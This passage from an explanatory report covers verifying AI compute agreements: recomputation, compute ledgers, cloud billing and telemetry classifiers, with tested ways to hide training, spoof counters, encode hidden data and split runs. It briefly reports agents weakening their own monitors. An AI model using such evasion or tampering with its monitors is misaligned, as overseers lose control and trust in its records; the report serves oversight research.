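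As in Shavit's inspections, a small sample is enough. If 3,000 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to pass every check. In theory, it has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating.

This reasoning is weaker when the checks produce false alarms. Comparing a model with an approved list gives a definite answer, but deciding whether a conversation amounts to fraud requires judgment. Cankaya proposes using AI "inspector agents" to make that judgment. If these agents wrongly flagged one sample in 1,000, then 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms, and a cheating operator could claim that a real violation was another false alarm. The two states would have to agree in advance on a way to investigate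 that reliably separates error from malice. Cankaya regards this as partly a political question and does not specify a procedure.

### What recomputation needs

A rerun can give a different answer even when everyone is honest, because computers round off numbers as they add them. Imagine a chip that keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

On the first line, each 0.4 is lost to rounding. On the second, the two 0.4s are added first, and their sum of 0.8 is enough to change the total. A language model chooses each word by comparing scores that come from billions of such sums, so a tiny difference occasionally changes a word, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

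The order of addition depends partly on how many requests the server handles together in a batch. A model's translation of the same text may therefore differ slightly when the server processes the request in a batch of 32 rather than alone. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) finds that common inference software gives identical results under identical conditions. A verifier who knows those conditions can reproduce the result bit for bit, in many cases without the slower settings that force consistent results.

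The prover would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights of the model, how the model was divided among chips, the versions of all the software, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size keeps changing during inference, and it takes a single number to record. The verifier doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya reproduced the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs in software. The method fails if the server uses operations in which many parts of the chip add to one total in whatever order they finish, because that order can change from run to run.

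*EigenAI* (2026) describes a stricter approach that fixes the conditions in advance. Each request runs on one declared type of chip with fixed software, drivers and clock speed, and the calculations give the same results for any batch size. Users accept results by default, and a request is rerun only if someone disputes its result. Fixing the conditions makes checking simpler but leaves the operator less freedom to change its systems.

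*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to rerun only part of a calculation. The company hosting a model records the numbers that enter and leave each block of the model's layers, and a customer then picks a block and reruns it. If a model has 80 layers in blocks of eight, one check repeats a tenth of the work. The method covers both fine-tuning and inference. However, the rerun takes place in a protected area of a commercial processor, which Cankaya doubts rival states would trust.

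The alternative to exact reproduction is to agree on a tolerance and accept differences within it. This is easier for the operator, but it leaves room for cheating. The operator could choose between two acceptable words to encode a secret message, or add an unreported request to a batch. If a link carries 100 kilobytes a second and the tolerance allows 1% of that to go unexplained, the operator could send out up to 86 megabytes of hidden data a day.

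Training is harder to rerun than inference. Most of its traffic stays on the backend networks, so the perimeter might have to enclose the entire cluster. Otherwise, taps would have to sample the fast links between accelerators, and engineers have not yet confirmed that they can split those signals reliably. A rerun also has to start from a saved checkpoint, as in Shavit's scheme.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. They let the prover show mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow to check every request but may be fast enough to check samples. A hundred GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less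 than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole numbers, so matching the accelerator's output exactly also requires reproducing its rounding. One researcher has done this for tiny models, but each proof took over a million times longer than the original calculation, and Cankaya lists the general problem as open.

### Limiting work that leaves no record

Recomputation can show that every recorded answer came from the declared model, but it can't rule out that the machines also did other work. A pod might use half of its capacity to answer customers and the rest to train a secret model. That training need not send any data over the tapped cable until someone copies the model out of the pod.

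The operator could try to bypass the cable by sending data through radio waves, sound or small changes in power use. Cankaya recommends shielded enclosures, filters on power lines and devices that transmit noise. The realistic aim is to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, since blocking them completely is much harder. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But the same leak could carry nearly 11 megabytes a day, or well over a million words of text, so limiting leaks to this rate would do little to stop an operator from secretly using a model to answer questions.

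Verifiers could also test what the machines hold in memory by filling all the free memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A server that had kept a secret model instead would have to fetch the missing data from somewhere else. Reading from its own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can measure this difference reliably. Filling the memory with random data can also erase a hidden model by overwriting it.

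Another check compares the declared work with the hardware's capacity. If rerunning a day's requests suggests they needed 60% of the pod's computing power, the operator has to explain the other 40%. However, inference rarely uses a chip's full arithmetic capacity, so there would be some gap even if the operator had declared all the work.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal analysis by a researcher in the field, rates how soon governments could introduce measures like these.

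| Measure | How it limits hidden training | Secure within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fast cables between server racks | Slows the exchange of updates | Yes |
| Cap the data rate on the remaining cables | Slows the exchange of updates further | Yes |
| Recompute a sample of outputs | Restricts outgoing data to what the declared model would produce | Probably, but leaks may still exceed 1% of traffic |
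| Wipe memory regularly | Deletes hidden models and partial results | Possibly impractical |
| Account for computing power or memory | Shows that the declared work fills the machines | Probably, but without a robust demonstration |

The two measures rated "yes" might not slow training much by themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successful attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, which a developer could run on monitored machines while updating the model in a small secret data center. The analysis concludes that at least one of three stronger measures would be necessary: accounting for more than 95% of computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of traffic could hide other data. No prototype had reached any of these levels when the analysis came out. The author was more optimistic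 about recomputation and memory checks in a later note, and expected prototypes within months.

### Six layers and confidential computing

Cankaya's plan mainly develops network taps, one of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. It also includes sensors, but these detect radio signals and sound leaving the servers, whereas Baker and colleagues would use sensors to measure the computing itself, for example through power use.

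Baker and colleagues want layers that are largely independent, so that a full version of any one could verify compliance if the others failed. In Cankaya's plan, the tap, the sealed perimeter and the isolated room all have to work, because the tap is of little use if data can leave by another route or if nobody can safely examine the data behind its hashes. Baker and colleagues' approach also covers undeclared data centers, which would have no taps but which a whistleblower or an intelligence agency might find.

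*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses two approaches to verifiable confidential computing, which would let an overseer confirm a claim about a calculation without seeing the data. For low-sensitivity calculations, the security features on chips such as NVIDIA's H100 already allow this on a limited scale. Extremely sensitive work would require major investment in secure data centers and the verification equipment around them. Cankaya's plan is for that kind of data center, since it assumes a state would not trust the security features of a foreign chip.

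Harack and colleagues are optimistic about some agreements, but they expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons. A fixed perimeter with guards and taps would not suit a drone. They also think near-term research could reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns about it.

### The verification system in Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, recommends a course of action called Plan A. In this scenario, the US and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

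The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes Plan A as a wish list and a road map, not a prediction. The plan aims to keep nearly all of the world's AI chips in monitored data centers.

To prevent secret training at these sites, Plan A would remove the backend network between server racks, wipe the racks' memory regularly, and use taps and recomputation to check the racks' outgoing traffic. Each rack could run only approved models and approved inference software. Verifiers would mainly have to confirm that a rack is running an approved model, which is a narrower task than the one Cankaya sets. Cankaya wants a record of every calculation so that verifiers can later check it against many rules, including ones that do not exist yet.

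### Objections to Plan A

Some critics doubt that control over large data centers is enough. In the public discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers might discover and publish a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of such research. Another participant called the criticism overstated because Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project replied that stricter limits would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. It was open to going further with enough political support, and had included a more restrictive alternative, Plan S, which it thought might be even better.

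A government could also hide chips before the agreement starts. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year earlier, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The central estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips, which one reader objected could be enough to build a superintelligence. The reply was that a secret project can copy algorithms more easily than it can obtain chips. Plan A therefore restricts algorithms but lets authorized computing power grow, so that hidden chips become a smaller share of the total. This answer assumes that the restrictions on algorithms hold. It also raises the objection that, if the agreement collapsed, developers could quickly use all the extra hardware in the race that the plan was meant to prevent.

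Other objections concern recomputation. A rerun confirms that a particular program produced an output, but a verifier might not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar program is training a model. The plan's designers replied that the verifier only has to check the program and its weights against the approved lists. When a critic asked why memory wipes were necessary if recomputation already covered every output, they described the wipes as a second defense in case some data leaked out unnoticed. They agreed that more research is needed on the risk that a computer the verifier trusts to rerun the work might leak users' data or the developer's methods. Even a small leak could do harm, because a valuable algorithm may take up only a few pages.

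*What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint so far but argues that its weakest point is human conduct. Even if the monitoring works, officials may explain away evidence of a violation. The risk is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, as with a rerun that gives a slightly different answer, and when acting on it would require a leader to end a valuable agreement.

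## Company and cloud records of computing use

The verification system in Plan A depends on an agreement between governments and on equipment still in development. An AI company could start sooner with a compute ledger, a record that assigns every accelerator-hour available to the company to a stated workload. Job schedulers and cloud bills already contain much of the data. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), outsiders could verify the amount of computing power and its division between training and inference now or in the near future. The main difficulty is showing that the ledger's entries are true and that they include all of the company's computing.

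### What the ledger contains

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies slow down by moving chips away from research that makes AI more capable and toward customers and safety research. The first half of the proposal is a detailed design for a ledger, with regular public reports and an outside auditor, so that a company that promises this can prove it to competitors.

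Larsen and Dean (2026) also published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put in place a more durable policy such as Plan A. They wrote the proposal quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

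The ledger covers everyday research as well as large training runs because a rule that only delays training runs lets researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The company can then use all of those methods at once when it gets permission for the next run. Someone could also steal the unused methods.

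Every ledger entry lists the GPU-hours, chip type and time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Responsible user | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job, if any; the jobs and agents that it started in turn |
| Inference for customers | API key or login | Model; number of tokens (word fragments) processed; transcript; whether the data feeds into training |
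| Inference for staff | API key | The same as for customers, plus any AI research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the job | Model; number of tokens; transcript; the workloads that it monitors |

The ledger has no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data. For those customers, an auditor would see how much text the model processed but not what it was about.

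The links between entries let an auditor follow a chain of work. For example, if an engineer asks an internal coding agent for help and the agent launches an experiment on 200 GPUs, the entries for the agent and the experiment point to each other.

### From entries to percentages

Companies own several generations of chips, so they next convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an NVIDIA H100. They then use both AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the work into capabilities work and other work.

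Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experimenting with algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal inference that supports these activities. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as the company can't gain much capability from work that falls outside it.

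The following hypothetical ledger covers two weeks, or 336 hours, at a company with 1,000 H100s and 400 newer chips. Each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, so the company has 1,000 × 336 + 400 × 336 × 2.5 = 672,000 H100-hours to account for.

| Work | Chip-hours | Factor | H100-hours | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 100,000 (newer) | 2.5 | 250,000 | Capabilities |
| Experiments on training data | 80,000 (H100) | 1 | 80,000 | Capabilities |
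| Coding agents for research staff | 20,000 (newer) | 2.5 | 50,000 | Capabilities |
| Customer requests later used for training | 17,000 (H100) | 1 | 17,000 | Capabilities |
| Other customer requests | 153,000 (H100) | 1 | 153,000 | Customers |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 30,000 (H100) | 1 | 30,000 | Safeguards |
| Safety research | 36,000 (H100) | 1 | 36,000 | Other research |
| Spare or broken machines | 20,000 (H100) and 4,400 (newer) | 1 and 2.5 | 31,000 | Idle |
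| No entry | 10,000 (newer) | 2.5 | 25,000 | Unexplained |

Capabilities work comes to 397,000 H100-hours, or 59% of the total. If the company had added chip-hours without converting them, the figure would be 46%, because the newer chips do most of the research. A conversion factor of 2 instead of 2.5 would give 56%. A company could therefore make its result look better by choosing a convenient factor, and Dean and Larsen want each report to state the factors used.

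The last row comes from subtraction. The company's 400 newer chips account for 134,400 hours, but its entries and idle time cover only 124,400 of them. If it used all 10,000 missing hours for capabilities work, the true share would be 63%.

### Reports and audits

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. In their example of a company that has not slowed down, capabilities research takes 64% of computing, and customer requests that feed back into training take another 2%. Other customer requests take 19%, and idle machines take 7%. Safeguard classifiers and other research take 4% each. After the company shifts chips away from capabilities work, that work takes 20% and customers take 51%.

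The report would also describe the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of that computing were in the wrong category, the chance of drawing at least one miscategorized project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If 2% were, the chance would be about 45%. A reader might still not recognize a miscategorized project, since the company writes the descriptions.

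According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish that the computing it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no other computing. To check the allocation, the auditor could rerun a sample of jobs or compare ledger entries with energy readings, an approach that *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines for individual chips. Ruling out other computing requires an inventory of chips, including rented ones, because checking the ledger alone is not enough.

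False reports should also have legal consequences. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. US securities regulators already take an interest in what companies tell investors about AI. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus as the Limits of AI* (2026) reports that the enforcement director of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in October that it would act against inadequate disclosures. The SEC's concern is protecting investors, so it might take an interest in a misleading compute report only if the report affected them.

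### Weaknesses of the basic ledger

Dean and Larsen themselves argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They list seven kinds of attack. Five affect the path from the chips to the database and could leave a job with no entry or a false one. The other two are using computing outside the company's declared supply and misclassifying capabilities work.

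When a cap applies, a team has a reason to describe a borderline project as safety research, and a manager has a reason to buy a service from another company instead of running it in-house. Both can happen without an outright lie, so Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company does neither. Executives could still deceive the auditor, or employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge. But a legal duty to report would probably lead chief executives and boards to check their own companies more carefully.

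AI agents that start jobs could also interfere with the records of those jobs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. He recommends keeping records out of an agent's reach and treating the agent's own account as a claim instead of evidence. For a compute ledger, this would mean the scheduler writes each entry and the agent has no permission to change it.

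Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, the error could stay at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate for a proposed audit, not a trial result. It depends heavily on the chip inventory, because an auditor can see how many hours are in dispute, which limits the error from misclassifying known jobs, but there is no such limit on the error from undeclared chips.

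If 6% means six percentage points of all the company's computing, a reported fall from 66% to 20% would be clear evidence of a real change. However, a company that reported exactly 15% could have a true figure of 21%, so the ledger would be much better for detecting a large shift than for enforcing a precise cap.

Honest companies could also reach different figures for the same work. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes that financial auditors can rely on shared accounting principles, while computing has no equivalent standard. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such a standard, partly to leave less room for gaming and to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. These two aims conflict under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, which counts mixed projects as capabilities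 work. This closes a loophole, but under a strict cap it also gives a company a reason to drop safety research that also makes its models more capable.

### Showing that too few chip-hours remain

A treaty might ban training runs above a certain size instead of limiting the share of computing that goes to research. For this case, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a form of accounting that does not require an explanation for every hour:

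1. Inspectors locate the chips and set aside sites that could not support a large run.
2. Each remaining data center keeps a register of what its chips do.
3. The verifier checks that the register is correct, for example by rerunning some of the declared work.
4. The data center shows that the hours without a verified explanation are too few for a forbidden run.

The last step is a calculation:

largest possible hidden run in FLOP = unexplained chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second

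A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month and 87.6 million in a year. The table gives the share of those hours that a hidden run would need if the chips worked at full speed.

| Size of forbidden run (FLOP) | Chip-hours needed | Share of one month | Share of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 278,000 | 3.9% | 0.32% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.78 million | 39% | 3.2% |
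| 10²⁶ | 27.8 million | More than the site has | 32% |

One proposed international agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out such a run over a year, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6% of this site's hours. The requirement is stricter over a year than over a month because an operator could save a checkpoint and continue the run in the next month's unexplained hours. A verifier who checked each month separately could find an acceptable 3% gap every time and still miss the run.

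A training run at full speed is the worst case for the verifier because a slower run needs more hours. Scattered gaps of a few minutes on different machines are less useful for training than a week in which a thousand chips are missing from the register, so a verifier should look at the pattern of the gaps as well as their total.

By the same arithmetic, a 6% error at a very large company with a million of these chips would leave about 526 million chip-hours a year unaccounted for, enough for 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at full speed. Dean and Larsen's ledger might therefore be convincing evidence that a company had moved most of its chips to customers, but not that it had done no secret training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar objection to aggregate figures such as the ratio of training to inference, which its author expects to be insufficient against covert development.

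Scher and Thiergart call the argument about remaining hours "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying work. They assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state. Rerunning declared jobs would need a data center that both sides trust, which they say would be hard to achieve. Classifying work by power use would be difficult, though temporary access to the code would help by giving verifiers correctly labeled examples. Splitting work across sites also weakens the first step, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. The verifier might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers.

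Limits on networking, like those in Plan A, could reduce the number of hours that need an explanation. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that have fast connections to each other but whose link to everything else is only fast enough for users' text. If inspectors can confirm the limit, they can largely exclude those chips from the calculation without knowing what the chips are doing.

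### What a cloud bill can confirm

An auditor can compare a developer's entries for rented chips with the cloud provider's billing records. To charge by the hour, the provider has to know which account rented which type of chip and for how long. These records are useful because the provider loses money if the bill shows too few hours, and the customer loses money if it shows too many. For the ledger above, an auditor could ask the provider whether the company really rented only 400 of the newer chips.

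High prices make such errors more costly. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. Cross-investment between the companies could weaken this check, because a provider that owns part of a developer has less reason to insist on an accurate bill.

A cloud bill doesn't show what the computing was for. On a long contract, it may also show only the hours the customer reserved, not the hours the chips were in use. A company that runs its own data centers receives no bill for them, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as purchase records and inspections.

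The rental market also extends beyond the largest cloud companies. SF Compute vets data centers and rents out their capacity, and its chief technology officer travels the world to find more. One promising site was a set of AI servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop. When a developer rents through an intermediary like this, the data center's operator may not know who the developer is, and the intermediary may be the only company that does.

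### Finding a run split across accounts

A developer could hide a run that exceeds a compute limit by dividing it among several accounts. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, four accounts that each use 3 × 10²⁵ all appear to comply, although together they reach 1.2 × 10²⁶. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this "compute structuring". The term also covers other changes to a workload that help a developer avoid regulation. They derive a possible detection method from realistic assumptions about what a cloud provider can observe.

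If one provider hosts all four accounts, it can compare them. Useful clues would plausibly include a shared owner or payment method, chips that start and stop together, and steady traffic between accounts whose holders claim to be unrelated. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, such as two departments of the same company. The clues would give the provider a reason to ask questions. It would need to add up the hours only after establishing that the accounts were used for one run.

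Accounts with different providers are harder to connect because each provider sees only its own customers. A regulator, or an organization that the providers trust with commercially sensitive data, would have to combine the records. Physical evidence could also help. For example, grid operators can see the same load cycle across the sites of a distributed run.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers how an operator might evade an international ban. It proposes surprise inspections, because evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the others. The operator could make this harder by disguising its traffic. MIRI still concludes that inspections and its other proposed methods together would make a secret operation highly unlikely to succeed. This conclusion assumes a treaty with strong inspection powers, which an ordinary cloud provider or national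 regulator does not have.

### What the law requires

The US came closest to a general duty to report computing in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that section 4.2(a) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require extensive reports from AI developers. The order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models. It also covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips like those in the example above. These owners had to report their clusters' location and total computing power, but not how the clusters were used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

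Pistillo and Villalobos identify several ways around training-compute thresholds. A developer might fine-tune an existing model, enlarge it, or use it to help train a new one. It might also improve results by using more computing for inference, which a training threshold does not count. If a developer takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds 10²⁶ but each stage is below it. Whether a 10²⁶ threshold applies then depends on whether the law adds the stages together. A ledger that links each job to the models and data it used would make it possible to add them.

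The explicit logging duties in the EU's AI Act cover the operation of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and do not require data centers to log their training jobs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Article 19 requires the companies that provide these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

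The act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to training. Developers must document the computing resources and time used to train a model, and regulators can request this information. These records give a total for each model but don't list other work done on the same chips.

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires them to be transparent and report safety incidents, and it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to keep a complete record of their computing use. Logs from power and cooling equipment fall under separate industrial rules, where any apply.

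On November 16, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an export control rule on renting advanced chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a license to send chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. If a data center does not answer questions about its customers, BIS will treat it as a potential violator. Exporters can send chips to US-headquartered buyers in some countries without a license if they report the shipments monthly.

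The rule's status was still unclear in late November. ChinaTalk gives its effective date as November 19, but *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sheppard, says it takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which had not happened at the time of writing. BIS also maintains that the restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies has applied since 2023, which Sheppard expects will surprise many companies.

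The rule should produce better records of who rents chips, including customers who go through an intermediary. It does not require anyone to record what the chips compute, and ChinaTalk reports that it does not currently cover data centers inside the US. Outsiders still have to rely on estimates. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad provided more than a third of China's AI computing power. In November, using a new model, it estimated about a fifth.

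Guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA covers the technical records in more detail, but it is not a law. Their October 2026 practices for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents list four layers to monitor: the model, the software that lets it act, the host computer and the network. The TechRadar article objects that these leave out identity records, such as which agent used which login or API key. Dean and Larsen's ledger would include some of this information.

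The article also gives a practical reason for keeping logs. One false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would by then have had no logs of either incident to examine.

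## Experiments on telling what a machine is running

Researchers have tested two ways for an auditor to check a label in a compute ledger, such as a thousand GPU-hours marked "customer requests". One is to measure the machine's power draw, temperature or memory use while it runs and infer the kind of work from that. The other is to check the calculation itself, by rerunning it or by asking the operator for a mathematical proof.

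### The 95% figure

Policy papers cite an accuracy of 95% in support of the first approach. Ansari, for example, writes that classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using indicators such as power consumption and network bandwidth. The data came from the MIT Supercloud cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an earlier policy paper, gives the same figure but describes the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten architectures.

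The original experiment was narrower and covered only AI training. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran common neural networks on the cluster's NVIDIA V100 GPUs and labeled 3,430 jobs by hand. The classifier had to name the network, out of 26 variants of ten designs, from about a minute of GPU readings. The readings covered how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was free and in use, two temperatures, and power draw, but not network bandwidth. The best result was 93% for a minute from the middle of the job but only 83% for a minute from the start, possibly because loading data looks much the same for every network.

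Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used the same jobs and achieved accuracy above 95%. They divided each job's full record into windows and gave the classifier the average or the spread of the readings in each window. Their baseline, which used a single stretch from the middle of each job, reached 90%. Always guessing the most common of the 26 variants would be right for about 7% of the jobs.

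Even this result may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 records, which Weiss and colleagues appear to have split at random into training and test sets. Records from two GPUs in the same job could then fall in different sets, and the classifier would be tested on jobs it had partly been trained on.

The 95% is therefore the accuracy of naming a network when the job is already known to be AI training. The classifier had no category for inference, scientific computing or an idle chip, so it would have labeled a weather simulation as one of the 26 networks. The work aimed to help data centers run more efficiently, and nobody involved had a reason to disguise a job. A dishonest operator could change the readings the classifier relies on, or run a kind of job it was not trained on.

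In April 2026, Ansari pointed out that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion, and that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Several studies have since filled part of this gap.

### Telling training from other work with built-in counters

Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) tested whether they could tell if a GPU is training a model. They took nine readings, one second apart, from the chip's ordinary counters, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference, and 185 other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

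Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It correctly sorted 98.2% of 30-second windows, recognizing 98.9% of those that contained training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, it still correctly sorted at least 99% of the undisguised work on that GPU model.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% is low for a single decision but high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a GPU that is not training a model would set off about 88 false flags a day if the errors were spread evenly. In practice, the errors probably cluster in a few unusual workloads. A verifier could wait for several flags in a row before acting, or raise the threshold and accept that it would miss more training.

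Rahman and Tajdari also acted as the operator. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and then retrained the classifier to recognize them. It detected every disguise it was trained on. Its accuracy averaged 92% on families it was not trained on, but fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings. Training across several GPUs was harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. But Rahman and Tajdari designed both the attacks and the defense, and a state with more time might find better disguises.

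Inference sends data through the model once, while training also works backward through the model to calculate how to change each weight. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. An operator can spread this energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid it. However, a verifier who does not know how much text the machine processed cannot tell from energy alone whether it did a little training or a lot of inference.

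These results assume that the counter readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the software can report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a real system would need a protected way to read the counters, signatures on the readings and a secure start-up process for the monitoring software. Genuine readings may also be imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA states no accuracy for the total-energy counter on its A100 generation of chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid relying on trusted counters. Its method gives the GPU tasks such as large matrix multiplications and uses the timing of the answers to estimate how heavily the chip is being used. This could help show that a supposedly idle chip is in use, but it would not identify what the chip is running.

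### A current probe on the power cable

A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem of false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and measured changes in the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 other workloads. A random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

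The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights. This update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power. Inference has no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful information at frequencies below about 20 kilohertz. Cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256 had little effect on the results, so a much slower and probably cheaper instrument might be enough.

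Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. When a classifier was trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the remaining one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule that checks for the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. They added the rule for that disguise, so its success is weaker evidence that the method would catch disguises nobody has thought of yet.

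The experiment used a single H200 GPU, so the classifier may not work on other hardware. A verifier would also need physical access to the operator's servers and probably a continuing presence on site to protect the probes.

### Looking for departures from declared work

A verifier cannot collect examples of every disguise in advance. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records what the permitted work looks like and treats anything different as suspicious:

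1. The verifier records the current while the GPU does only the declared work, which in this test was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. A program learns what is normal from these recordings.
2. The program scores a second set of recordings of declared work by how unusual each five-second window looks. The verifier sets the threshold so that only 5% of these windows exceed it.
3. During monitoring, an alarm starts when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

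Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. On the test day, 0.6% of the windows of text generation and 0.1% of the idle windows exceeded the threshold, and the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor also flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in each of five kinds of disguised training.

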